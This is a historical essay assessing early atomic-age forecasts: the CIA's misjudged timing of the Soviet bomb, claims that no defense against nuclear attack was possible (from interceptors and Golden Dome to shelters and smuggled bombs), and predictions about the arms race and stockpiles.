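People still disagree about how badly American intelligence failed, largely because they compare the Soviet test with different predicted dates. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in Ohio in October 1949 that the test had come several months before the Chiefs' earliest estimate, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States*. Burr (2019), an analyst at the National Security Archive, writes that it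 came one to four years sooner than analysts expected. Houghton puts the gap at almost four years, and all three can be correct. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) gives the Joint Chiefs' forecast as the mid- to late 1950s, which would mean that Bradley's "several months" greatly understated the error. He may have been quoting the earliest date the Chiefs thought possible, when the date they thought likely was years later.

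### The uranium estimates

The CIA had little information about the Soviet bomb program. It had no agents in the Soviet Union, and when it began dropping recruits there by air in 1949, the Soviets arrested nearly all of them immediately and shot them. Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on atomic energy when the war began. So the analysts tried to infer the program's progress from things they could measure, such as factories and raw materials. Uranium seemed the best of these, because nobody can make a bomb without it and geologists had surveyed its deposits.

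Groves had spent two years trying to keep uranium from the Soviets. Under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in June 1944, he and the British bought up uranium around the world through the Combined Development Trust. It came to control 97 percent of the known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. In March 1945 he arranged for 612 American bombers to destroy a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because the Soviet army was going to reach it first. A month later an Anglo-American team took about 1,100 tons of ore from a works near Stassfurt, in what would soon be the Soviet zone. From 1946, export controls also kept vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel from the Soviets.

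But having 97 percent of the known supply was a weaker position than it sounds, because hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, when its main use was as a yellow pigment. The CIA's figures for Soviet reserves came from prewar surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. The Soviets' ore was poor, sometimes only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the Americans had ore that was at least half uranium. Low-grade ore takes longer to refine, but it is still usable.

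Franck and colleagues had seen far fewer figures than the CIA, but their crude argument from the size of the Soviet Union led to a better forecast than the surveys did, because it allowed for uranium that nobody had found yet.

The analysts were right that limited access to uranium would hold back the Soviet project, but they misjudged how much. Gordin writes that the American stranglehold on uranium did significantly hamper the project.

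### The calcium from Bitterfeld

They also had good evidence that their uranium figures were too low. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year.

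Chemists can use very pure calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury sees no other use that could account for such a quantity. In mid-1947 the source at Bitterfeld supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of the calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the German scientist Nikolaus Riehl was making uranium metal. Riehl had previously worked for the Auergesellschaft, the company whose plant Groves had bombed.

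The CIA calculated that the calcium would let the Soviets make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But its analysts believed the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide available and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons a month, the oxide would have run out in less than nine months. Either the Soviets were making far more calcium than they could use, or they had more uranium than the surveys showed.

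In a summary dated 1 June 1947, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium. But they trusted the surveys and argued that the estimated uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the Soviets had enough metal for a very small pilot reactor at most.

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the case, blamed the mistake on hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom had come from science, were more comfortable with hard data than with reports from spies. That may explain their first reaction, but not why they persisted, since they soon had hard data on the calcium too. Later in 1947 the agency analyzed samples and confirmed that they were pure enough for making uranium, and wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the production figures.

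In July 1948 the CIA told the president that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of how fast a Soviet stockpile could grow, but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. One month after the Soviet test, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed estimates of the uranium supply that rested entirely on geological reasoning. British intelligence had also relied on estimates of the uranium supply when it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

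The agency also gave the question little attention. Its estimates office wrote about eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

### The American timetable

Since the analysts didn't know how fast the Soviets were working, they based their estimate on the pace of the Manhattan Project. The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942 and the first American bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, thirty-one months later. In their summary of June 1947, the analysts supposed that the Soviets had just reached the stage of the first American reactor. Adding thirty-one months gives January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

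Steury thinks the American experience was a poor guide, because the Soviets had advantages that the Americans had lacked: German experts, spies' reports, the published American account and the certainty that a bomb would work. In a secret memorandum of September 1945, about 300 scientists at Los Alamos had also advised the government not to judge Soviet progress by the American record, since other countries could now skip much of the laboratory work. They thought it "highly probable" that another country would have a bomb within a few years.

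The American pace proved an excellent guide. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946. Adding the time the Americans took to get from their first reactor to their first test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. The analysts counted from the right stage and assumed the right speed, and their starting date was only about five months too late.

They mistakenly treated this as the worst case, assuming that the Soviets would probably be slower than the Americans had been. By December 1947 they were telling a senator that a Soviet bomb was doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. Steury thinks this change probably came from their faith in the export controls. The analysts' worst case from June 1947 missed the test by only four months, so their forecast had become much less accurate by December.

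Many Americans also had a low opinion of Soviet science. Houghton quotes a joke, remembered by the physicist Herbert York, that the Soviets couldn't smuggle atomic bombs into American cities in suitcases because they hadn't yet worked out how to make a suitcase. President Truman doubted that "those Asiatics" would ever build a bomb. Educated people had more respectable grounds for doubt. Soviet officials were backing Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics as contrary to Marxism, and had sent geneticists who disagreed with him to labor camps. People could reasonably wonder whether physics would be next. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* devoted its entire May 1949 issue to the subject, three months before the Soviet test.

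### Stalin's crash program

Groves had judged the Soviet economy by what it could manage in normal times, but Gordin argues that Stalin imposed abnormal conditions. Without having to worry about unrest, Stalin could force a ruined economy to put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population, send prospectors across Central Asia for uranium, and strip factories from Eastern Europe for the chemical industry the project required.

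Some skeptics had come close to seeing this. In November 1947 Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, reported that, according to the best American opinion, the Soviets still had years of work to do. He argued that they could not concentrate unlimited manpower on the bomb unless they were willing to "neglect dangerously other major developments". He assumed that they would not accept this risk, but they did, and his forecast failed.

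Langmuir told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would have their first bombs in about three years if an arms race developed. His reasons were largely about the regime, which he thought had an advantage because it could regiment a large population and had no strikes or unemployment to deal with. He also expected the Soviets to have plenty of uranium. Stimson warned Truman that shutting the Soviets out would lead to a secret race "of a rather desperate character". Gordin therefore goes too far when he writes that Groves "and everyone else" failed to count on Stalin.

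### Who guessed long and who guessed short

One of the three lessons Gordin draws from these forecasts is that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer wait for the Soviet bomb. Groves, who had the most access, predicted the longest wait. Gordin explains this partly by the uranium monopoly, which was so secret that most forecasters knew nothing about it.

Bush and Conant are exceptions to this pattern. They had overseen the bomb project from its early days, and the Department of Energy describes Bush as perhaps the president's closest adviser on it. Yet their forecast was one of the shortest and, if anything, too short. Franck's committee and the 300 at Los Alamos also expected a bomb within a few years. They were insiders too, though each group knew mainly its own part of the project.

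The manufacturers' evidence impressed Groves most, but it didn't lead others to his estimate of twenty years. When the manufacturers spoke to the Interim Committee in June 1945, they gave estimates for single plants. DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like Hanford, if they had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought they could have an electromagnetic plant fully running in three years. Only the vice president of Union Carbide, whose company ran the gas diffusion plant, said ten. The committee concluded that the United States had a lead of three to ten years in production facilities, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. DuPont's estimate was the relevant one because the Soviets took the plutonium route.

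The date of a forecast explains the pattern better than the forecaster's access to information does. Compton and Oppenheimer, the other well-informed people Gordin counts as pessimists about Soviet abilities, were speaking in 1948, when nearly everyone overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take. Laurence, a newspaper reporter, gave the same date as Compton that year. Of those who gave dates in 1945 and 1946, Groves was the only one with wide access who settled on a very long estimate.

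The forecasters' interests may also have influenced their estimates. Gordin thinks the Air Force predicted a short wait because it would be delivering the American bombs, and the Navy predicted a long one because it feared becoming obsolete. Marginal Revolution credits the Air Force as the only institution to get the date right. If both accounts are correct, its accurate forecast came from self-interest. The scientists had an interest too, since a short monopoly strengthened the case for international control. Bush and Conant made their forecast in a paper arguing for such control. The paper was secret, so they weren't trying to sway the public, but they were trying to persuade Stimson.

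Gordin's second lesson is that forecasters kept saying "five years" as time passed. The clearest case is the CIA. The middle of its range was about five years away in October 1946, and its most probable date was still five years away in July 1948. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, an influential Republican, thought in December 1945 that the Soviets could build a bomb in perhaps two years, but by the following April he was writing that the secret would probably last no more than five. It was reassuring that so many people agreed on one number, though they had reached it by different arguments and often meant different things by it.

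A forecaster can reasonably push back the expected date somewhat as time passes without a bomb. If someone in mid-1945 thinks the Soviet bomb is equally likely to come in any month from the start of 1948 to the end of 1952, the middle of that period is mid-1950, five years away. If no bomb has appeared by the end of 1948, the middle of the remaining period is the end of 1950. The expected date has moved back six months, but the wait has shrunk from five years to two. To keep saying "five years", a forecaster would have to think that three years of work had brought the Soviets no closer, which makes little sense for a country building reactors.

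The CIA's analysts had learned little since 1946 that could show Soviet progress was slow. They mostly had an absence of news, which Soviet secrecy would have produced whether the work was going well or badly. Soviet boasts didn't help either. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", almost two years before his country tested one.

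The physicists' forecasts came closest, though their reasoning was incomplete. Gordin thinks they underrated the industrial work, and points out that the problems Groves predicted, such as the uranium shortage and the state of Soviet heavy industry, slowed the Soviets most. On this account, the physicists were right because Stalin overcame obstacles they had never properly considered.

The Franck committee said very little about how the Soviets would build factories. But Seitz and Bethe considered technology and uranium as well as physics, the Los Alamos group saw how much easier it is to build something that is known to work, and Langmuir understood what a dictatorship could do. Each of them had part of the explanation. Groves had probably the most difficult part, because he knew how much work there was to do, but his forecast was still the worst because he badly misjudged how hard the Soviets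 would try.

### Scientists against officials

In 1945 and 1946 the scientists predicted the date of the Soviet bomb much more accurately than the officials did. Those who gave dates expected it in two to six years, and Szilard, the least accurate of them, was off by two years. One of Groves's public forecasts was off by more than eight years and another by sixteen. The CIA's first estimate was off by more than two years.

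However, the scientists did no better than a simple guess would have. Gordin notes that only one country had built a bomb by 1945, and that it had taken three and a half years. Someone who assumed that the Soviets would need the same time, starting from Hiroshima, would have predicted a bomb by February 1949. This guess would have been seven months too early, about as accurate as the Franck committee's forecast. The scientists' knowledge of Soviet physics seems to have helped mainly by giving them no reason to abandon the simple guess, whereas Groves and the CIA, who knew other things, persuaded themselves to reject it.

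By 1948 the scientists had lost their advantage in forecasting. Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory where Franck's committee wrote its report, now said that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote in a letter that April that he expected the Soviets to be without a bomb "for a long time to come". He called this "a bad guess" when a lawyer confronted him with the letter at his security hearing in 1954.

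The CIA's failure was partly a failure of scientists. The analysts who followed the Soviet project were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, and they trusted the wrong number despite their training.

When Truman announced the Soviet test, the chemist Harold Urey spoke for American scientists: "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." Time printed this without mentioning Compton or Oppenheimer. Urey's claim was fair for the scientists who had warned the public in 1945 and 1946, because their forecasts of the Soviet bomb were right or partly right. Official forecasts were mostly wrong. The main exception was the forecast by Bush and Conant, who were scientists themselves.

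## The claim that there was no defense

Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, Americans needed a way to stop Soviet bombs or survive them. The atomic scientists had been telling them since 1945 to expect neither. The earliest version of the claim was modest. Franck and colleagues wrote that science had often produced protection against the weapons it made possible, but could not promise to do so this time, and that protection could "come only from the political organization of the world". In public the claim became a slogan. Harold Urey campaigned on it, and Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, made the technical case in *One World or None*. By TIME's summary, he argued that even the most elaborate precautions would let a good proportion of the bombs through, and that a few would be enough.

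Some generals expected a defense. In November 1945 *Scientific American* reported General Arnold's view that every new weapon of offense brings forth a weapon of defense, "even in the case of the atomic bomb". General Andrew McNaughton, who chaired the joint Canadian-American defense board, said that defenses were "already clearly in sight", according to *Time*. Yet four months later *Time* reported that none of the contributors to *One World or None*, who included Arnold, believed in an effective defense. Either Arnold had changed his mind or the reviewer had misread him.

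Navies had countered the shell gun with iron armor and the submarine with depth charges, so the generals had reason to expect that someone would find a defense against the atomic bomb too. The scientists had to explain why this weapon was different.

### How good a defense would have to be

On 28 August 1944, the defenders' best day, the British shot down 97 of the 101 German V-1 flying bombs that approached England, and four reached London. About 2,300 flying bombs hit London over the eighty days of the main attack, but the city kept working because each bomb carried only about a ton of explosive. Londoners would not have considered the defense a success if the four that got through on 28 August had been atomic bombs.

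If a defense stops each warhead with probability *p*, and success against one warhead doesn't affect success against the others, the chance of stopping all *n* warheads is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through, of 10 | Chance that none of 10 does | Average number that get through, of 100 | Chance that none of 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 20 | Practically zero |
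| 90% | 1 | 35% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even a defense that stopped 95 percent of warheads would let through an average of five out of 100. To have a 50 percent chance of stopping all 100, it would need a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each one.

The 0.6 percent figure is correct only if the failures are independent, which they may not be. A defense might instead work perfectly unless the enemy has found a trick that defeats it completely. If there is a 5 percent chance that the enemy has, the average number of warheads that get through is still five, but the chance that none does rises to 95 percent. The enemy, however, is looking for the trick and will probably attack only after finding it.

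The argument also assumes that a few bombs are enough, which people disagreed widely about in the 1940s. Torrey (1949), in *Letters on Blackett's book*, contrasted the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who thought a decisive result against the Soviet Union would take thousands of atomic bombs, with the journalist William Laurence, who thought it would take fifty. If Blackett was right, a defense that stopped half the bombers would have helped a great deal, because the attacker would have had to build twice as many bombs. Even then, a single bomb mattered to Ridenour's readers, who wanted to know whether their own city would survive a war rather than how many bombs it would take to win one.

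"No defense" could mean that nobody could intercept the bombers or missiles, that people on the ground could not protect themselves, or that nobody could find a bomb hidden in a city. The evidence differs greatly among these three claims.

### Stopping bombers and missiles

In the early 1950s the threat still came from bombers. The blogger johnw, in *Candor about the Art of Defense I*, quotes an estimate from the period that the United States might intercept 20 or 30 percent of an attack. By 1953 Oppenheimer was more guarded than the scientists' slogan, writing that he did not believe any defense of cities would be a permanent solution, though "of course we cannot today be certain".

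Long-range missiles made defense harder. In the 1960s the US Army planned to stop incoming warheads with nuclear-armed interceptors. Critics, including Hans Bethe, replied that an attacker could add cheap decoys faster than the defender could add interceptors. The Army eventually opened one site, in North Dakota, and closed it within months. A treaty with the Soviet Union limited both countries to small missile defenses from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was supposed to make nuclear missiles obsolete, but it never put a working weapon into orbit.

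The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains why missile defense has been so difficult. A defender has three chances to hit a long-range missile. The engines burn for the first three to five minutes, which makes the missile easy to see, but an interceptor has to be very close to reach it in time. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defender has time to aim, but there is no air to slow a light decoy more than a heavy warhead, so the two travel together. The last phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute, and an interceptor can protect only the area around it.

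The system that now defends the continental United States is designed to hit warheads in the middle phase of their flight, using interceptors based in Alaska and California. By the end of 2023, its interceptors had hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success and failures were independent, firing four at each warhead would stop a single warhead about 96 percent of the time, and all of a group of ten about two-thirds of the time. But failures caused by decoys would not be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others.

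The American Physical Society study used assumptions that favored the defense. It considered an attack by North Korea with one missile or ten, and left out multiple warheads, maneuvering warheads, and any attack by Russia or China. It still judged American capabilities to be low and likely to stay low for fifteen years. By then the United States had spent about $400 billion on missile defense over more than 65 years, and no system had proved effective against realistic long-range missiles. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with an earlier edition of the study (Breaking Defense, 2022). The agency has secret data that the physicists lack, but it also has an interest in defending its own program, and the public test record supports the physicists.

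Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, is said to stop 80 to 90 percent of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that neither this record nor the performance of Israeli and American defenses against Iranian ballistic missiles is evidence that a shield over the United States would work. Short-range rockets are slow and simple, and don't release decoys in space. Even the same success rate would give less protection against nuclear warheads. If a defense stops 90 of 100 conventional rockets, the other ten may wreck ten buildings, but a single nuclear warhead over a large city could kill a million people.

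### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a shield against missile attacks of every kind, including those from "peer" countries, meaning Russia and China. That May he put the cost of the shield, now called Golden Dome, at $175 billion, PBS reports. He wanted it to be operational by 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The Congressional Budget Office calculated in May 2026 that a system with broadly the capabilities he had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years, most of it for interceptors in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls these interceptors the program's most contentious element and describes them as satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. The budget office assumed 7,800 of them, which together could engage only ten targets at once, according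 to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Satellites in low orbit circle the earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to reach a missile in the few minutes its engines burn. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the office's conclusion that a full-scale attack by Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system, and its warning that engaging a missile does not guarantee defeating it.

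General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says outside cost estimates misunderstand its design, and puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he described aims much narrower than those in the president's order. The first stage, due in 2028, will combine existing systems to defend against "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, depends on technology such as directed energy. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027.

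The program may not get that far. In August, Guetlein warned that it would probably end if it didn't get more money (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*). In November, a Republican-led Senate committee cut the president's $17 billion request in its draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

The scientists' slogan is weaker against Guetlein's narrower aims, because a defense that is hopeless against 100 warheads may be worth having against one. If an unstable government fired its only missile, or an officer launched one without orders, a defense with a 95 percent chance of stopping it would probably save a city. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* adds that defenses give leaders time and options in a crisis. These are reasonable arguments for a limited system, if it works, but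 they don't show that anyone can protect a country from a large attack, which is what the public wanted to know in 1945.

### Scattering the cities

The Franck committee thought that dispersal was the only apparent protection if an arms race began. It calculated that an enemy with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. In 1945 an attacker could easily have picked a hundred areas of five square miles each whose destruction would have been a severe blow to the United States. But the country covers about three million square miles, and if Americans spread their factories and homes so thinly that no 500 square miles held much of either, an attack would not be worthwhile. The committee admitted that the difficulties were "staggering", and suggested that the eight or ten years before other countries caught up might be the only time available for dispersal.

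Military planners had similar ideas. *Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security*, a statement of War Department thinking, called for dispersing basic industry, possibly with duplicate plants underground, and for an underground White House. The United States never carried out dispersal on the scale the committee had proposed. Millions of Americans moved out of the city centers over the next decades, but only to suburbs of the same cities.

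Bigger bombs would have ruined the dispersal plan anyway. Mueller gives the example of 2,000 one-megaton bombs, each with a destructive radius of five miles. Together they would flatten about 157,000 square miles, more than 300 times the area the Franck committee had planned for. The committee had partly allowed for this, since it recommended dispersal only while bombs were scarce.

Mueller points out that 157,000 square miles is less than 5 percent of the country. In theory, then, most of a population spread evenly across it would survive the blast and heat of even that attack, though not necessarily the fallout. But no democracy was going to move everyone out of New York and Chicago.

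### What shelters can do

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, had little faith in shelters. In *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), he pointed out that the first test had shaken the ground for more than twenty seconds, and that some scientists thought it practically impossible to ventilate a deep shelter without letting in radioactive gas. He thought the only way to save people in cities was to evacuate them during a crisis, which would be nearly as hard as sheltering them. He also noted that a few high-flying planes would give much less warning than the fleets of bombers that had sent Londoners underground.

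The evidence from Nagasaki was more encouraging. Mueller reports that about 400 people in cavelike shelters there were unhurt, although they were close to the point beneath the explosion. Many steel and concrete buildings also survived in both cities. But the 400 people lived because they were already inside when the bomb went off, so Brodie was right about the warning.

Shelters matter most for people outside the target area, who have time to reach them before the fallout arrives. A prominent Cold War study, which Mueller summarizes, estimated that an attack on American missile silos, airfields and submarine bases would kill between 2 and 20 million people in the first month, mostly through fallout, depending mainly on wind, weather and shelter. For an attack that also included cities and industry, the study's highest estimates were 155 to 165 million deaths. Shelters could therefore save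 millions of lives if the attack was limited to military targets, but most of the population could still die if it included cities. The Emergency Committee had told the public that preparedness was futile, and this was bad advice for people who lived downwind of missile silos.

### Bombs under the counter

An attacker could avoid all these defenses by smuggling the bomb in. The Franck committee warned that an enemy could place "infernal machines" in every major city in advance and set them off together. Edward Condon, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, wrote in *One World or None* that twenty thousand tons of TNT "can be kept under the counter of a candy ...". He argued that any house within a mile of a target could be hiding a bomb, and that the United States would have to become a tighter police state than any in history to guard against this.

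The Federation of American Scientists, in its 2007 introduction to the book, calls Condon's discussion "frighteningly relevant" to an age of terrorism. His physics was sound enough, since a bomb does fit in a truck or a ship's hold, and shielding can block much of the radiation that detectors can pick up from uranium and plutonium. But in eighty years nobody has set off a smuggled nuclear bomb in a city, and the United States did not have to become a police state to prevent it.

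Brodie's forecast was better because he asked who would want to smuggle bombs. He thought hidden bombs would hardly appeal to an aggressor, except in ports that foreign ships could easily reach. He also dismissed as "almost too preposterous" the idea that the victim wouldn't know who was responsible. A government that smuggled bombs would therefore face the same retaliation as one that sent planes. Terrorists may not fear retaliation, but they first have to get plutonium or enriched uranium, and Mueller doubts that many have seriously wanted to.

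Oppenheimer said in 1946 that three or four men with smuggled bombs could "blow up New York". Mueller replies that a bomb of Hiroshima's size, exploded on the ground, would destroy about 1 percent of the city's area. Four would destroy about 4 percent, so taken literally Oppenheimer exaggerated about twenty-five times. But area is a poor measure of what such an attack would do. *One World or None* estimated that one bomb exploding above Manhattan's Gramercy Park would kill 300,000 people. A bomb exploded on the ground would do less blast damage but spread far more fallout.

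Mueller is more persuasive about later claims. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, wrote that terrorists with one bomb would "destroy our economy", and the political scientist Graham Allison has said they could "destroy civilization as we know it". Neither claim follows from the destruction of about three square miles. Japan suffered two atomic bombings as well as the firebombing of its other cities, and its society and economy survived.

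Mueller also compares this alarm with the fear of poison gas after the First World War, when a former War Ministry official warned British peers that 40 tons would be enough to kill everyone in London. During the war, it had taken more than a ton of gas, on average, to kill one soldier. The comparison is unfair to the atomic scientists, because their weapon had killed about 103,000 people in two cities within four months. Some physicists worried that their colleagues were exaggerating the danger. Robert Bacher, who had helped to build the bomb at Los Alamos, complained in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science Monthly, 1950) that some frightening statements concerned events too improbable to deserve serious attention yet.

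The boldest forecast came from a scientist who said in 1974 that people would have to expect a nuclear explosion that killed "a lot of people" every four or five years. Even one every five years would have meant about ten by 2026, but there have been none. If such explosions happened at random at that average rate, the chance of 52 years without one would be about 1 in 33,000.

### Three verdicts

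Through 2026, the scientists have been right that a large attack could not be intercepted. Nobody has built a defense that could protect a country's cities from a full-scale nuclear attack, and the Golden Dome program does not promise one in its first stage. The scientists set no end date, so a future invention could still prove them wrong. Arnold and McNaughton were wrong over the same eighty years, although Arnold's general rule held for aircraft and short-range missiles. The scientists also did better here than the simple guess that a defense is found for every weapon, whereas their forecasts of the Soviet bomb did no better than a simple guess. They did better on interception because they saw that earlier defenses had only needed to stop some of the attackers.

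The claim that there was no defense was partly right about civil protection. No shelter program could have saved the cities, but shelters could have saved a great many people, especially from fallout. The Franck committee claimed that dispersal would make an attack less tempting, which cannot be tested because no government tried it on the scale proposed.

Condon's warning about smuggled bombs can't be tested, because he said what an enemy could do but gave no date by which anyone would do it. No known smuggling attempt has tested whether the authorities would find a bomb in time. The 1974 forecast gave a rate, which turned out to be wrong.

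## Forecasts of the arms race: bigger bombs, missiles and stockpiles

In June 1945, Franck and colleagues considered whether a country that couldn't stop a nuclear attack might protect itself by owning so many bombs that no enemy would dare start a war. They expected this to fail. American industry would produce more and better bombs, they wrote, but a rival who feared being "outnumbered and outgunned" might be tempted to strike first. Without an agreement, the race would be on in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They thought other countries might catch up in eight or ten years if the United States kept working hard.

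### Who started racing, and when

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was the first publicly known demonstration of the atomic bomb. Two weeks later, the Soviet order *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* (State Defense Committee, 1945) established a committee to oversee the building of a bomb. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, chaired it, and its members included Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran economic planning. Until then the Soviet project had stayed on a laboratory scale.

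The Americans were slower to start racing, probably because they had no competitor. They had 6 bombs at the end of 1945, 11 a year later and 32 at the end of 1947. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, count only 60 bombers fitted to carry them on 1 December 1948. By 1 January 1950, four months after the first Soviet test, there were 225 such bombers.

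The Franck committee also predicted that American reactors could provide "a really substantial stockpile" in five or six years. The United States had 369 bombs in 1950 and 640 in 1951, which is substantial. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, few people knew of this forecast because the passage is missing from the version that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in May 1946.

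### When the Soviets drew even

The table below shows how many warheads each side had. The Soviet figures, and the American ones before 1962, are from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which reprints estimates by the specialists Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The American figures from 1962 to 1986 are official and come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The 2026 estimates are from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). The official American figures and the 2026 estimates leave out retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

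| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | American warheads for each Soviet or Russian one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 11 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 |
| 1951 | 640 | 25 | 26 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 | 12 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 |
| 1967 (American peak) | 31,255 | 8,339 | 3.7 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,393 | 0.96 |
| 1986 (Soviet peak) | 23,317 | 45,000 | 0.52 |
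| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 0.84 |

The eight or ten years in the committee's forecast ended between 1953 and 1955, when the United States had at least twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The Soviet stockpile passed the American one in 1978, thirty-three years after Hiroshima.

But the committee never defined "drawing even", and other measures give other dates. The Soviets were close behind in weapon design within ten years. They tested a bomb that got part of its energy from hydrogen fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. They took longer to catch up in long-range warheads than in total numbers. At the start of 1981, the United States had 9,000 long-range warheads and the Soviet Union had 7,000, according to Defense Department figures reprinted by Norris and Cochran. The Soviets were well ahead in total explosive power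 in the later part of the Cold War, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997).

In a private talk at the University of Chicago in September 1945, *General Considerations Concerning the Atomic Bomb* (Szilard, 1945), Szilard argued that once a country had enough bombs to destroy all of its enemy's cities, more bombs might be worth little. He thought the Soviets would more likely than not have enough in six years. By "enough" he meant the equivalent of 10 million tons of TNT, or about 500 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

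Six years later the Soviets had 25 bombs. The United States had only just passed 500, so Szilard was expecting the Soviets to keep up with a country that had started first. He also gave the House of Representatives a figure of six years that October. If he meant a stockpile there too, he overestimated the speed of Soviet progress. By 1962, Soviet bombers and missiles could carry about 500 warheads to the United States, many of them far more powerful than the Nagasaki bomb. On Szilard's measure, the Soviets took at most about seventeen years to draw even.

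He also told senators in late 1945 that the United States would be at a disadvantage in an atomic arms race. According to a newspaper report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, he estimated that Americans would need ten years and $20 billion a year to scatter their industries and population, while the Soviets would need two or three years. Neither country dispersed on anything near that scale. If either side was at a disadvantage in the 1950s, it was the Soviet Union. At the end of 1956 it had 40 long-range bombers, while the United States had more than 1,100 B-47s, which had a shorter range but could carry hydrogen bombs.

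### How the damage grows with the size of the bomb

The forecasts about bigger bombs depend on a rule that Szilard explained in the same talk. A blast spreads in three dimensions, so a bomb that is to do the same damage ten times as far away has to fill 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times the volume. The radius of destruction therefore grows only with the cube root of the energy. Szilard reckoned that 10,000 tons of TNT, or 10 kilotons, would destroy buildings within about a mile. For a bomb of *W* kilotons, the radius in miles is then

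*r* = (*W* / 10)^(1/3)

A bomb would need 10 megatons to destroy the area within ten miles, a thousand times the energy of a 10-kiloton bomb, which destroys the area within one mile. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the bigger bomb would destroy only a hundred times as much. A thousand 10-kiloton bombs would destroy ten times the area of the big bomb with the same total energy, but one big bomb is easier to deliver.

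In the body of its original report, the Franck committee predicted that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy more than ten square miles of a city, though the summary gives only five.

In August 1952 the United States began producing the Mark 7, which weighed 1,650 pounds and came in versions of up to 60 kilotons. The committee had assumed that 20 kilotons would destroy about three square miles, which implies about six for 60 kilotons. That is more than the figure in the summary but not more than the one in the body. Under Szilard's assumption, which gives larger areas, 60 kilotons would destroy slightly more than ten square miles. In the 1960s light bombs became powerful enough to destroy more than ten square miles under both assumptions.

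The committee made a worse mistake in the same paragraph. The original report predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the first test, thirty-five days later, was about that powerful. The edited text replaces the phrase with "At present, it may be", so anyone who reads only that version will miss the error.

### The hydrogen bomb

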